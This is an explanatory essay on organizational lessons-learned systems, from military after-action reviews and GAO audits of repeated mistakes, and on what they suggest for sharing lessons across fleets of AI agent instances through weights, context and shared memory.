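# Organizational lessons-learned systems as precedents for learning across fleets of AI agents

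## What is a lessons-learned system, and why compare it with a fleet of AI agents?

A lessons-learned system is the people, rules and tools an organization uses to collect what its members learn in their work, check it, store it, share it and apply it elsewhere. Armed forces, government agencies and large firms have run formal systems since the 1980s so that the second unit to meet a problem does not have to solve it from scratch. Developers of AI agents (AI models that carry out tasks with software tools) now face a similar problem, because many copies of one model can work at the same time, and by default no copy has any record of what the others encountered.

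### One lesson, from report to reuse

In November 2000 the US Navy's unclassified store of lessons held 5,120 active entries. One was to add a third to the medical inventory when evacuating civilians from a tropical country in crisis. *Bridging the Lesson Distribution Gap* (Aha, Weber and colleagues, 2001) prints the lesson without its history, but a lesson would normally have reached such a store roughly as follows.

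A medical officer on a tropical evacuation runs short of supplies and reports it afterwards. Somebody ashore checks whether the supplies really ran out and whether the climate was the reason. If so, the report becomes a database entry that records the task, the conditions under which the lesson applies and the suggested change. Months or years later, a different staff plans another evacuation. If the planners find the entry, believe it and see that it fits their case, they load a third more supplies. If they don't, the second operation runs short just as the first did, even though the Navy has a correct and well-kept record of the cause.

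Lessons can also be lost at the first step, when nobody submits them. In one example from GAO's *Military Training*, a 1995 report by the audit office of the US Congress, staff at a large Air Force wing had worked out a lesson about radar systems that identified friendly aircraft as hostile, but they never submitted it to the major command above them.

### What counts as a lesson learned

People use "lesson learned" for nearly everything from the first complaint to the final change, so it helps to distinguish three terms. An observation is a report of something that happened, before anyone has checked it or drawn a conclusion from it. A lesson identified is a conclusion drawn from observations, with a proposed change that nobody has made yet. A lesson learned is one that has led the organization to change what it does, and the change has proved to work.

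Official definitions differ on when a lesson counts as learned. *Dynamics of Knowledge Transfer in Organizations* (Barrett and Snider, 2001) compares two of them. The Marine Corps in 1994 defined lessons learned as procedures to "work around" shortfalls in areas such as doctrine, equipment and training. The Army in 1997 defined them as validated knowledge and experience drawn from observations and historical study. By the Marine definition, our medical officer has a lesson learned as soon as he or she has a way of coping, such as borrowing from another ship, even if the shortfall remains. By the Army definition, the database entry qualifies once somebody has checked it, even if no planner ever opens it.

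Both services' definitions allow an organization to report many lessons learned without changing its behavior. The current Army definition rules this out. The U.S. Army's *Army Lessons Learned Program* (2022), the regulation that governs the service's system, defines an observation as a first-hand note or comment and a lesson as one or more validated observations. It uses the term "lessons learned" only when a resolved problem or a best practice has produced "an internalized change to capability, process, or procedure". The medical entry would become a lesson learned when the standard loading list changed.

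NATO (2022) asks for even more in its handbook for lessons-learned staff. A lesson identified needs an established root cause, a recommended remedy and a named authority that can order the remedy. A lesson learned is the improved performance, which validation must confirm "when necessary". Somebody would therefore have to check whether the larger stock was enough in a later tropical evacuation. The words "when necessary" allow staff to skip that check, but it is better to ignore them when judging whether a system works, because an untested change may not have improved performance.

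The Army and NATO use "validation" for different steps. The Army means reviewing incoming observations for accuracy and relevance, before there is a lesson. NATO means checking after the change that the remedy worked, and warns in a footnote that others use the term differently. Both checks matter, and validation in the full sense means testing both whether a proposed lesson is true and whether the change it recommends works. A lesson can pass the first test and fail the second. For example, the tropical climate may well have caused the shortage, but an extra third may still be too little.

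### The five stages

The usual description of the lessons-learned process has five stages: collect, verify, store, distribute and reuse. It goes back to *Intelligent lessons learned systems* (Weber, Aha and Becerra-Fernandez, 2001), a survey of commercial, government and military systems.

Collection can be passive or active. In a passive system, staff wait for reports to arrive. The Marine Corps largely worked this way, and its officials told GAO that they received fewer than half of the after-action reports on major exercises. In an active system, such as the Center for Army Lessons Learned, trained observers gather material in the field. Much of that material comes from after-action reviews, structured discussions in which participants compare what they intended with what happened and decide what to keep or change. Some of it concerns near misses, events that could have caused harm but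 did not.

At the verification step, a report either gains the organization's backing or goes no further. At Joint Base Charleston, an Air Force base in South Carolina, an airman fills in a form, squadron leaders review it, and the group vice commanders meet once a quarter to vet the submissions. They forward some to the command above. If the base itself has to act, an office gets the job and a target date. The American, European and Japanese space agencies agreed on three tests for a lesson, which are quoted in *Considerations for Implementing an Organizational Lessons Learned Process* (Fosshage, 2013). A lesson must be significant, meaning that it has a real or assumed effect on operations; valid, meaning factually and technically correct; and applicable to a specific design, process or decision. *Considerations in Acquisition Lessons-Learned System Design* (Snider, Barrett and Tenkasi,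 2002) points out that light checking lets in unsupported opinion and self-serving claims, while heavy checking discourages people from submitting anything.

Lessons are technically easy to store. The difficulty lies in what an entry contains and who can find it. Most entries are free text. Aha and colleagues broke theirs into four parts (the task, the conditions, the suggestion, and the event that the lesson came from) so that a later reader can judge whether the old case resembles the new one. Fosshage explains that a rule applies only when its conditions match perfectly, but a lesson can apply on a partial match if the reader understands the field well enough to see which differences matter. Entries are also hard to find when they are spread across many systems. Thomas and Schultz (2015), in *Lessons about Lessons*, count more than 30 separate lessons-learned systems that had grown up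 across the US Defense Department by the time it launched a common one in 2008.

Other people benefit from a lesson at the distribution and reuse stages. In the five-stage map, these people are readers who take the lesson from the store and apply it. NATO's process gives people another way to benefit. Once the responsible authority approves a lesson identified, it tasks a named body with carrying out the remedy, which may be a change to doctrine or procedure. The next planner then benefits by following the normal instructions, even without having heard of the lesson.

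### Stores that people search and lessons that come to them

Some lessons cannot become doctrine, either because they are true exceptions or because the organization keeps its lessons staff and doctrine writers far apart. Whether the rest become doctrine depends largely on who has to start the process.

A searchable store relies on users to look for the lessons they need. Aha and colleagues interviewed staff and intended users at several organizations, including the Navy, NASA and the Department of Energy, and found that the intended users did not use the stand-alone databases available to them. They list the assumptions behind such a database: that users think searching is worth it, that they have the time and skill to find the right entry, that they can interpret it correctly, and that something reminds them to look in the first place. The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy, because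 a planner who doesn't suspect that the climate affects medical supplies has no reason to search for "tropical".

When lessons are mailed out, planners don't have to search for them, but a lesson may arrive long before it is needed. A planner who receives the medical lesson in March has to recall it in October, when the evacuation comes up. Aha and colleagues therefore built the delivery into the planning software. Their program compared the planner's current task and what the planner had entered about the situation with the conditions of every stored lesson, and displayed a lesson when the match was close enough. If the planner accepted the suggestion, the plan changed accordingly.

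They tried this on simulated evacuations with a simulated user. For 100 starting situations, the software produced one set of plans with 11 Navy lessons available, including the medical one, and another set without lessons. The team then ran each plan ten times through their own evaluator. With lessons, the mean duration of an operation fell from 39 hours 50 minutes to 32 hours 48 minutes, and casualties among evacuees fell from 11.48 to 8.69 percent. These figures should be treated with a lot of caution. The difference in duration reached only the 10 percent significance level, and the team had drawn on the available lessons when they wrote the evaluator, so the advice was more or less bound to be good. They also compared lessons with no lessons, rather than with the real alternative, a database that planners have to search. The test does support the claim that plans can improve a good deal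 if the lessons are right and turn up at the right moment.

### What an AI fleet is, and where its experience can be kept

Today's AI agents run on models. A model's weights, a very large set of numbers fixed by training, determine how it behaves. An operator can run many copies of the same model at once. Each running copy is an instance with its own task and context, and many instances working on different tasks make up an AI fleet. One instance may be repairing a payment program while another sorts insurance claims, and neither has access to the other's work unless somebody has built a channel between them.

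Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of memory in AI agents, write down how an agent chooses its next action:

a_t ~ π_θ(a_t | I, o_t, m_t), where m_t = Retrieve(M, o_t)

Here a_t is the action at step t, and π_θ is the model, which gives each possible action a probability; θ stands for the model's weights. I is the standing instruction, o_t is what the agent receives from its surroundings at that step, and m_t is what the software has fetched from an external memory M. Experience can enter the formula in three places.

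The first is the weights, θ. A developer can build a lesson into them by training the model further, and every instance that runs on the new weights then applies the lesson without looking it up. Training is slower than writing a note, and it leaves no separate entry that anyone could later read, correct or delete.

The context is the text an instance can read while it works, consisting of I, o_t and m_t. A lesson in the context can take effect immediately, but it reaches only that instance and is lost when the task ends unless something has saved it.

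Shared memory is the store M when many instances write lessons to it and retrieve lessons from it. It is the closest thing a fleet has to the Navy's database, and it has the same central weakness. In the formula, an entry in M affects a_t only if the retrieval step selects it. Luo and colleagues still list coordinating shared memory among the problems for future research.

Their survey also sorts memories by how much work has gone into them, much as the military does. Some systems keep a record of what an agent received and did, which corresponds to an observation. Others store a critique or correction of a single run, which could count as a lesson identified. The most ambitious systems compare many similar runs and extract general rules. The U.S. Army calls something similar a "trend", but requires three or more validated observations from multiple sources. Three runs by instances of one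 model would be three events, but it is doubtful that they would count as multiple sources.

### Where the comparison holds and where it strains

| Stage | In an organization | In an AI fleet | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Members file reports; observers gather them | Software logs each run; an instance may summarize it | Logging needs no goodwill, but a summary can still be wrong |
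| Verify | Reviewers check facts, cause and relevance | A person, an automatic test or another instance checks the proposed lesson | A checking instance may share the writer's error |
| Store | Database entry or handbook | Entry in shared memory | Employees also carry lessons in their heads; an instance that has ended carries nothing |
| Distribute | Search, mailing, or display inside a planning tool | Retrieval puts entries into an instance's context | Nobody has to remember to look, but the match may be poor |
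| Reuse | Another unit changes its plan | Another instance acts with the lesson in its context | The effect ends with the context |
| Change standing practice | New doctrine, procedure or training | New standing instructions, or further training of the weights | The change can reach every instance at once; staff take up new doctrine unevenly |

The last row is NATO's second exit and lies outside the five stages.

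Some of the differences between an organization and a fleet favour the fleet. Snider and colleagues note that where members of an organization share little background, a lesson needs more explanation, and sometimes translation, before others can use it. Two instances of one model, however, share all their training. Employees may also keep quiet about a failure because it embarrasses them or because they have no time to write it up, and neither problem applies to a log file. Retrieval in a fleet is also more like the planning software of Aha and colleagues than like a search box.

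The same uniformity removes a protection that organizations get without effort. Suppose the medical officer was wrong, and the stocks ran out because a supply ship came late. "Add a third in the tropics" would then be superstitious learning, which means drawing a confident lesson from an outcome that the supposed cause did not produce. In a navy, there is a fair chance that some reviewer or planner with different experience would find the lesson odd. In a fleet of AI agents, the instance that writes the lesson, the one that checks it and the thousand that retrieve it may all share a tendency to find it plausible. The result is correlated error, in which many instances make the same mistake at once because they share a model or a lesson, and it happens faster when the system distributes lessons well.

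So we can ask two questions about any such system, whether its learners are people or AI agents. Why do correctly recorded lessons so often fail to change what others do? And what stops a wrong lesson from spreading?

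## How does an after-action review produce a lesson, and does it improve performance?

In an after-action review, a unit turns observations into lessons, so this is the first point where it can adopt or catch a wrong lesson. The U.S. Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013) gives this work to the participants, who are to "discover for themselves what happened".

*The U.S. Army's After Action Reviews* (2023) dates the introduction of the after-action review to the mid-1970s, while *Learning in the Thick of It* (Darling, Parry and Moore, 2005) gives 1981. Both connect it with the National Training Center in California, where Army brigades fight mock battles in the desert. The Army's chief of staff thought line officers took a decade to accept it fully. The turning point was the Gulf War, when small groups of soldiers began holding reviews on their own, in foxholes and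 around vehicles.

### How the opposing force runs a review

The fullest description of the procedure comes from the unit that plays the enemy at the training center. The Opposing Force was a brigade of 2,500 that fought a fresh brigade of more than 4,000 every month. According to Darling and colleagues, it almost always won, and they credit its reviews for much of this. Their account is friendly, since Moore had commanded the unit and all three authors worked for a consulting firm. The Opposing Force also knew the ground and had practiced on it far more than its visitors. Its record is therefore weak evidence that reviews help units win battles, but the account shows in detail what a careful review involves.

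The process begins before the battle, when the senior commander writes an order with four parts: the task, its purpose, the commander's intent and the desired end state. In one example, the task was to seize key terrain near Tiefort City so that the main force could pass safely to the north. The end state was control of that terrain, with all enemy units defeated or cut off from their supplies. The statement of intent is meant to let subordinates keep pursuing the goal if events don't follow the plan. Each subordinate commander then describes the mission, and their own part in it, back to the senior commander.

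Later that day or the next morning, everyone with a key role attends a rehearsal, usually on a scale model of the battlefield. The second-in-command calls out each phase of the battle. Each unit leader walks to the spot on the model where they expect to be and says what they will be doing, how, and with what resources. By the end, the plan has become a prediction that specific actions in a specific situation will produce a specific result. Without a recorded prediction, people can only compare the outcome with what they remember expecting, and they tend to remember having expected whatever happened.

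The units hold a review after every significant phase of the action, so the brigade gets through dozens in a week. Some are ten-minute huddles around the hood of a vehicle. The leader repeats the house rules, which include taking part, ignoring rank and sticking to problems at the group's own level, and senior officers admit their own mistakes first. The group then works through four questions:

1. What were our intended results?
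2. What were our actual results?
3. What caused our results?
4. What will we sustain or improve?

Participants can answer the first question from the order, and much of the second from notes and equipment records. Most of the risk of a wrong lesson comes from the third, because a battle happens once and the participants have to guess what would have happened if they had acted differently. At the end, the senior commander picks the two or three lessons most likely to matter in the next battle, since soldiers can't work on many at once and forget those they won't use soon.

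### The cave complex

In one exercise, the Opposing Force had to protect a cave complex holding a large store of munitions from a small, agile infantry unit. The attackers came by the route the defending commanders least expected. Scouts were slow to notice and report the change, and the attackers broke through the perimeter. The defenders had to move their reserve and forward units in a hurry, and much of their firepower arrived too late or never reached the fight.

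The first lesson from this was that a unit facing agile infantry must find and attack the soldiers before they can leave their trucks. Nobody can act on that as it stands, although it sounds right and a reviewer at a lessons database might well have accepted it. Scouts would have to work out which patrol routes and observation posts reveal infantry early enough. Staff would then have to turn the scouts' reports into artillery fire, in the dark and against a moving target.

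The lesson also rests on two assumptions that the brigade had not tested: that it could find the infantry sooner, and that doing so would have made a difference to the mission. If the reserve was in the wrong place, an earlier warning might have changed little. Darling and colleagues also quote a different improvement for fighting infantry. The brigade had been looking for trucks, but it needed to look for soldiers already on foot and to expect deception.

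In the terms used here, the scouts' late report is an observation and the rule about trucks is a lesson identified. The Opposing Force counts a lesson as learned only when soldiers have changed what they do and have seen the change work in a later fight. The senior commander expected a similar but more mobile enemy within weeks and told the leaders to rethink how many scouts they needed close to the objective. The published account ends before that fight, so it doesn't show whether the lesson was learned by that standard.

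This strictness comes from experience. According to Darling and colleagues, the brigade's leaders know that most lessons from a first round are "incomplete or plain wrong", because such lessons express what the unit thinks should work. This is the leaders' judgment rather than a count, but it deserves some weight because they are among the few people who routinely try their lessons out again.

A single successful retest is also weak evidence that a method works, since the next opponent may just be weaker. The brigade therefore tries the method again under harder conditions, such as at night or against an enemy with better surveillance. It can do this because it fights a new battle every few weeks. Naval planners with a lesson about medical supplies for tropical evacuations may wait years for one chance to test it.

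### Reviews that achieve little

Darling and colleagues also studied reviews at more than a dozen companies, nonprofits and government agencies, and found that few of the organizations learned much from them. At a large manufacturer, a team met to review a project that had failed for the third time. The leader had read the reports from the earlier reviews, and several hours in, she realized that the team was "discovering" the same mistakes again.

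Project managers at a telecommunications company held rigorous reviews at every milestone and devised a technical fix for each problem, but they intended the fixes for future projects and changed nothing in the current ones. Within months they had added so many steps and checks that the process itself was causing delays. Because they never tried a fix on a current project, they had little chance to find out which ones were worth the time.

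A public agency waited until multi-year projects ended, then sent their leaders a questionnaire. Few replied, and the replies were often glowing but useless. The manufacturer and the agency held their reviews after the work was over, while the telecommunications company held its reviews in time but did not apply the results to the work under way. Darling and colleagues chose these cases to make a point, so they don't show how common such failures are.

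Army reviews often fall short as well. Salter and Klein (2007) watched 40 reviews, most of them on videotape, by platoons and companies at a training center in Louisiana for *After Action Reviews*, a report for the Army Research Institute. Trainers who had observed the exercise led the discussions. Nearly all of them knew the steps and some were superb, but many, including some of the most proficient, ended up lecturing. One led a discussion of detainee operations even after the unit told him it had taken no detainees. Prepared slides made this worse, because trainers seemed to feel they had to get through them.

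The same report gives an example of how questions can uncover a less obvious lesson. A soldier's weapon went off by accident, and the obvious lesson was that the safety catch should have been on. When the trainer asked the unit what it had learned, it emerged that the soldier had had very little training on that weapon. The platoon leader decided to make sure that everyone could handle every weapon in the platoon. If the trainer had simply explained the safety rule, the unit would have learned something valid but missed the more useful lesson about training.

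Earlier Army research reviewed by Salter and Klein suggests that such questioning is fairly rare. In six taped reviews of command groups, the leaders made 1,959 comments and asked 354 questions, and units participated most when their leader asked the most questions. In another set of tapes, only a quarter of the reviews had high participation. Rank is part of the problem. Salter and Klein found that discussion of what to keep and what to fix went best when the lowest-ranking soldiers spoke first, because a driver has little to add once the sergeant has gone through the list. *We train hard so why don't we always learn*, an article on the Australian Army professional site The Cove, describes a review in which the people at the front ignored or argued with anyone who spoke up from the back row, until everybody was just waiting for it to end. The writer thinks nearly every soldier will recognize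 the experience.

This affects whether the lesson is true, as well as morale. If only the commander explains what caused the result, the review contains one person's theory, and the driver who saw something that contradicts it stays silent. The Army's current manual, announced in the U.S. Army's *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025), covers how to select, train and certify the people who evaluate units, and lists immediate retraining among the follow-up actions. This retraining is the closest an ordinary unit comes to the Opposing Force's retest.

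### How large is the effect?

Salter and Klein did not measure whether the units performed better afterwards. Many other researchers have, mostly in experiments that compare people who held a review with people who did not, or the same people before and after. A meta-analysis pools such experiments. Because one experiment scores flying and another scores surgery, it first converts each result to a common scale called d:

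d = (average score with a review − average score without one) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much scores normally vary between people or teams. If a test has a standard deviation of 20 points, a d of 0.67 means that the group with reviews scored about 13 points higher. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a review did better than about 75 percent of people without one.

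Keiser and Arthur (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)*, pooled 61 studies covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and found an effect size of d = 0.79. They compare this with the 0.67 that Tannenbaum and Cerasoli estimated in 2013 from 46 samples containing 2,136 individuals and teams. The two figures measure slightly different things, since the 2013 one covers performance alone and the later one combines several measures of training success. Both effects are large for a practice that takes so little time, with sessions in the 2013 analysis averaging 18 minutes.

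People often quote the 2013 result as a 25 percent improvement in performance, as Muñoz et al. (2022) do. The 25 percent corresponds to a move from the 50th to the 75th percentile, and the other percentages in the 2013 analysis fit the same conversion. The figure does not mean that a unit hits 25 percent more targets or makes 25 percent fewer errors.

The average of 0.67 may also be a bit high. Three samples had very large effects, between 2.8 and 4.7, and without them the average falls to 0.54. Studies with objective measures averaged 0.58, against 1.07 for those that relied on someone's rating. Forty of the 46 samples came from simulations, and the six from real work averaged 0.56. Many studies did not randomly assign people to groups. The gain is probably better summarized as a little over half a standard deviation, which is still substantial.

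That average also applies only to reviews that met the 2013 analysis's criteria. They had to involve active self-discovery, aim at improvement rather than judgment, deal with specific events and draw on more than one source of information. A coach telling somebody how to improve did not qualify. Many of the reviews that Salter and Klein watched drifted towards that kind of coaching, so organizations whose reviews don't meet the criteria should expect less improvement.

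### What makes a review work better

The two meta-analyses agree that a review helps most when it is aligned, meaning that a team reviews the team's work or an individual reviews their own. The size of this advantage is uncertain. In the 2013 analysis, team reviews had a d of 1.20 when researchers measured team performance and 0.41 when they measured individuals. But two of the three very large effects were in the first group, and without them 1.20 drops to 0.55. Keiser and Arthur had more studies and still found that alignment consistently helped.

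They found the same for objective records of the performance, whereas the 2013 analysis had found almost no difference between reviews with and without aids such as video. An objective record should help with the second of the four questions, what actually happened, because participants don't have to rely on memory or on the most senior person's version. It is less clear how best to use one. In *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)*, Keiser examined 91 studies and noted that researchers have mostly treated the technology as a side issue.

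The evidence on whether a review needs an outside leader has shifted. In 2013, reviews with a facilitator appeared three times as effective as those without (effect sizes of 0.75 and 0.25), but only two samples lacked a facilitator. Keiser and Arthur later found that the most effective combinations were teams leading reviews of their own work as a team and self-led reviews that used objective records. This may be because trainers often lecture. A firm structure helped in the military but made little difference in healthcare.

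Most reviews concentrate on what went wrong. Ellis and Davidi (2005), in *After-Event Reviews*, tested whether soldiers learn more if they review their successes too. The participants were 98 men on a navigation course in an elite Israeli unit. Each soldier memorized a route and then walked it alone without using a map, trying to reach about five points as fast as possible. After each exercise he had a one-on-one review of roughly 15 minutes with a commander. One company reviewed only failures, as was usual. The other reviewed failures and successes. Scores were available for 76 soldiers:

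| Exercise in the second week | Failures only | Failures and successes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 54.4 | 46.4 |
| Second | 65.7 | 63.9 |
| Third | 71.3 | 76.4 |

The company that reviewed both improved faster, by 30 points against 17, and the difference in trend just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .05). The companies' overall averages did not differ significantly. The result is suggestive at best. The faster company started 8 points lower and so had more room to improve. Each company also had its own three commanders, so differences between the commanders could have produced the same pattern. The army did not allow a group without reviews, so the experiment compares two kinds of review but can't show what either adds to practice alone.

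Ellis and Davidi's interviews also support the idea. They asked ten soldiers from each company about one success and one failure, and mapped the causes they gave. Before the change, soldiers in both companies gave about seven causes for a failure and four for a success. After a week of reviewing successes, the second company's maps of successes had grown from 4.2 causes to 7.3, while the first company's had gone from 3.8 to 4.0. When the first company switched to the new method, its maps grew to 7.1. A longer list of causes is not necessarily more accurate. Still, a soldier who explains a success only by saying that it went well cannot notice that he found two of the points by luck, and may repeat a method that did not help him.

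### Do people who were not there learn too?

All these results come from people who took part in the review, nearly always after doing the task themselves. Organizations also want the written conclusions to help units that were somewhere else, and a d of 0.67 among participants is very little evidence that they will.

In *The Effect of Filmed Versus Personal After-Event Reviews on Task Performance* (Ellis, Ganzach and colleagues, 2010), 112 people did a simulated business task twice. Between attempts, some had a personal review, some watched a film of a review and others took a break. Both review groups improved significantly more than the break group, so people can learn from a review without speaking in it. But those who watched the film had just done the task, so they could compare what they saw with their own decisions, and they were about to try again.

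*Observers Learn the Same as Participants Throughout Simulation, Debriefing, and Over Time* compared 59 students who took an active part in a simulation with 60 who observed it. The researchers found no significant difference in knowledge after the simulation, after the debriefing or four weeks later, even when students had to apply it to a similar case. By then both groups had forgotten a significant amount. This suggests that people don't have to perform the task to learn from it, although the test measured knowledge rather than what the students would do. However, the observers had watched the whole event, and neither experiment included people who had only a written lesson.

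People who only read the summary of a review will probably benefit less than those who took part. Participants know details that the summary leaves out, such as how dark it was or which radio failed, and can use them to judge whether a new situation is similar. They have usually argued about the cause and heard the objections. They also have more reason to care about the result, because they will soon face the task again. Readers get the conclusion without most of this, so they have much less to check it against if it is wrong.

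This gap matters a great deal for AI fleets because an instance that retrieves a lesson from shared memory is always reading someone else's review, even when another copy of the same model wrote it. Shared training reduces how much the writer has to explain, but the reader still lacks the details of the event that were in the writer's context, unless the system has stored them too.

The Opposing Force largely avoids the problem by passing on lessons through people rather than documents. Its commander attends the visiting brigade's reviews to explain the assumptions behind his plans and answer questions. A third of its leaders transfer to other units each year and take their habits with them, though they also leave folders of notes for their successors. When the Army sent the regular regiment overseas, a National Guard unit took over the role, and after a year the Army was satisfied with its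 work. Darling and colleagues see this as powerful evidence for the review process. It may be, but the Guard unit had fought alongside the regiment for ten years, so its members had learned the lessons as participants long before they took over.

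## Why do armed forces repeat mistakes they have already recorded?

A brigade that reviews its own battle can change its habits before the next one, but it can't redesign a radio, retrain another service's operators or warn a unit on the other side of the world. Armed forces run force-wide lessons-learned systems for those jobs. GAO has audited the American systems repeatedly since the 1980s and kept finding units that repeated mistakes already on file. One explanation is that the systems fail mostly after a problem is recorded, because nobody is obliged to fix it and prove that it has been fixed.

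### The route from a report to a change

Until 2026 the Army's system centered on the Center for Army Lessons Learned at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. In 1995 it had about 25 analysts, who gathered observations from exercises and operations, looked for trends and published bulletins. The Army's 18 specialty schools were responsible for changing training and doctrine. Officials at several of them told GAO that they used the lessons but kept no record of the resulting changes. Later, the center also took emerging issues to an Army-wide forum, which looked for solutions ranging from doctrine to equipment, and kept its material in a database that all the services share.

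That database belongs to the Joint Lessons Learned Program, which handles problems that involve more than one service. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Lessons Learned Program* (2012), since replaced by newer rules, describes the procedure. Suppose the Air Force issues an air tasking order during an exercise, to coordinate aircraft from several services on a mission, and a Navy carrier cannot receive it. The regional command running the exercise has 45 days to share its main observations. Staff review the observation and, if they confirm it, turn it into a lesson. They then decide whether the problem needs fixing or the lesson only needs sharing.

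The lowest headquarters that can fix a problem is supposed to do so. This problem needs two services to agree, so a general, an admiral or a senior civilian has to sign a memorandum to the Joint Staff, which serves the Joint Chiefs. The Joint Staff names a responsible office and draws up a plan with an end state, milestones and an estimated completion date. Finally, somebody evaluates whether learning has occurred. If it has, the program distributes the result as a lesson learned; otherwise, the lesson goes back a step. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Lessons Learned Program* page now lists five phases in the same order: discovery, validation, resolution, evaluation and dissemination.

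On paper, this comes close to NATO's strict definition, since a named office has to act and someone has to check the result. The check comes before final distribution, which should limit the spread of untested advice but adds some delay. However, a problem that involves more than one service is assigned an office and a deadline only if someone senior is willing to sign for it.

### What the auditors found in 1995

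In a 1993 report on the American relief mission in Somalia, the Air Force admitted that "almost every problem" there was already in the joint database. "We end up paying again to achieve the same undesirable results," it went on. GAO quoted the passage in its 1995 audit and found similar repetition in every service. These are four of its examples:

| Problem | Earlier occurrence | Later occurrence |
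|---|---|---|
| Services could not reliably pass air tasking orders to one another | Gulf War, 1990–91 | Haiti, 1994 |
| The Air Force deployed an airlift communications system without qualified operators | Gulf War, 1990–91 | Somalia |
| Staff lacked training on the system that schedules military sea and air transport | Exercises since the early 1980s | Joint report of 1991 |
| Commanders put together a joint headquarters ad hoc | Reports since the late 1980s | Somalia |

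The military already had the information in all four cases. Better search would not have helped much, because a captain who reads that the Air Force and the Navy use different communications systems still has to work with both.

The audit also found many problems in collecting lessons, before they were stored. The Marine Corps officials who were missing more than half of their after-action reports blamed a lack of emphasis by commanders. They sent reminders but did not normally check who had complied. One Air Force command collected only five lessons from all the exercises and operations of 1991 because its units lacked the right software. At another command, a control center tracked which units had been on exercises and followed up on missing reports. So collection improves when somebody is responsible for it, and ownership matters before storage as well as after.

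The Navy did not enter a lesson if its database already held a similar one. This kept the database tidy, but nobody could tell from it which problems kept coming back, because a mistake made by fifty ships looked the same as a mistake made by one. Merging near-identical entries in a shared memory for AI agents also makes retrieval cleaner, but designers should at least keep a count of what they merge.

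Few people used the lessons that the services did store. One Air Force command had a database of more than 4,000 lessons, but in 1994 it received about one request a week from its units. Units had to ask for lessons and wait for them in the mail, and some did not know that the database existed.

Follow-up was even weaker. The Navy did not set up a process for it until January 1995, and had not used it on any deficiency by May. The Army expected to have one for training and doctrine that September. The Marine Corps, the Joint Staff and one Air Force command, however, could tell the auditors the status of each corrective action. Their problems recurred too, which the ownership explanation does not easily account for.

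Part of the reason is that the Marine Corps tracked only the deficiencies it had selected for action and had no systematic way to spot recurring ones. The Joint Staff let senior officials close an item once they decided that the corrective actions were complete and had worked. Regional commanders seldom tested a fix in their next exercise because no rule required it and they had too little time to study old problems before planning new exercises. An office could therefore be responsible for a problem, report on it regularly and close the item before the problem was fixed.

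GAO judged the lack of testing to be a major reason why problems recurred, but it did not compare commands that tested their fixes with commands that didn't. Good collection and distribution were evidently not enough for the Army. It had by far the largest lessons staff, distributed its material widely and was the only service that analyzed trends. Yet a 1992 Army report listed problems that units kept repeating, including badly coordinated reconnaissance and fire support, and many of them were still occurring in 1995. The evidence on the Army is thinner than for the other services because it comes mainly from an audit two years earlier.

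Staff turnover may also explain some of the repetition. Marine units went through their main training center about once every two years, and many of their members would have been new each time. Inexperienced units tend to coordinate artillery and infantry badly, and a training center exists so that they can make those mistakes before combat. If each new group makes the same beginner's errors, this is only weak evidence against the lessons-learned system. The air tasking orders are stronger evidence, since turnover does not explain why two services have incompatible equipment.

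### The fall in friendly fire

The audit includes one clear success. The Army analyzed the friendly fire incidents at the National Training Center between 1990 and 1993 and drew up a plan to reduce them. Incidents fell by more than half. GAO cited this as an excellent use of trend analysis and urged the other services to analyze trends too.

It is hard to say how much of the fall the plan caused. The audit's summary measures the fall from the start of the plan, but a later chapter measures it from 1990. Since the plan drew on data up to 1993, the two starting points can give very different results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were 100 incidents in 1990, 70 in 1993 and 48 in the latest count. The fall since 1990 would be 52 percent, but the fall since the plan would be 31 percent, and the drop from 100 to 70 would need another explanation.

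Even if the entire decline came after the plan, other factors could have contributed. The Gulf War took place during the period and may have made units more careful everywhere. The audit reports the change in the number of incidents, not in incidents per battle, so fewer or smaller battles would also have lowered the figure. Organizations tend to act on a problem when it is at its worst, and a very bad period is usually followed by a better one whatever anyone does. Units can also avoid hitting their own side by holding their fire, which has drawbacks that a count of friendly fire incidents does not measure.

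Still, a fall of this size is encouraging, and the plan probably contributed to it. Observers and electronic instruments record the battles at the training center, so the Army could count the same kind of event before and after the plan. It had no comparable figure for most of the other problems in the audit. But the Army analyzed the trend, made a plan and measured the outcome in the same case, so the fall is no better evidence for trend analysis than for follow-up.

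### A correct lesson can lose to other priorities

Some lessons go unlearned for decades even though anyone can read them. *Lessons Observed on Lessons Observed* (2014), an essay by the former Army planner Jason Fritz, gives three examples from the Vietnam War that General Donn Starry had published in a 1980 book on armored forces. The Army prepared its advisers to foreign armies poorly. It should have given armored cars to the military police and supply units that had to protect roads. It had also done almost nothing since the Second World War about scattered mines, the kind that soldiers in Iraq would call improvised explosive devices. By Fritz's account, the Army had dealt with none of these problems when it went into Iraq, and it did not fully field a vehicle built to survive such mines until early 2008.

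Fritz chose these lessons knowing which ones would matter later, an advantage an officer in 1985 did not have. But poor storage can't explain the delay, because a general had set the lessons out in a published book. Fritz blames gross negligence by the officers responsible for equipment and doctrine. Alternatively, the Army may have known of the lessons and preferred to spend its money on a different kind of war. Fritz himself notes that what mine protection the Army had came from equipment designed for high-intensity conflict. The Defense Department gave GAO a similar explanation in 1995, saying that many of the failings came from having to set priorities for limited resources.

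This is a serious objection to the ownership explanation. Even a named officer with a deadline might have considered Starry's lessons and rejected them. An obligation to fix a problem does not provide the money to fix it, but it can force somebody to record that the organization has decided to accept the problem, and why, so that a successor can reopen the decision when circumstances change.

### The later audits

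The 1995 audit led to plans for better training, trend analysis and follow-up. Twenty years later, GAO's *Operational Contract Support* (2015) examined lessons about hiring contractors to supply and support forces in the field. The Defense Department had spent billions of dollars on such contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan. Four of the six regional commands had built contractor support into their exercises, but much of the problem was that the Navy, the Air Force and the Marine Corps were generally not collecting lessons on it. Officials from the three services said they had no service-wide guidance on collecting these lessons and no requirement to train senior leaders in the subject.

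The later stages had problems too. Several organizations worked on such lessons separately, and none had the job of bringing the lessons together. The joint database had no label for the subject, so users could hardly search for it.

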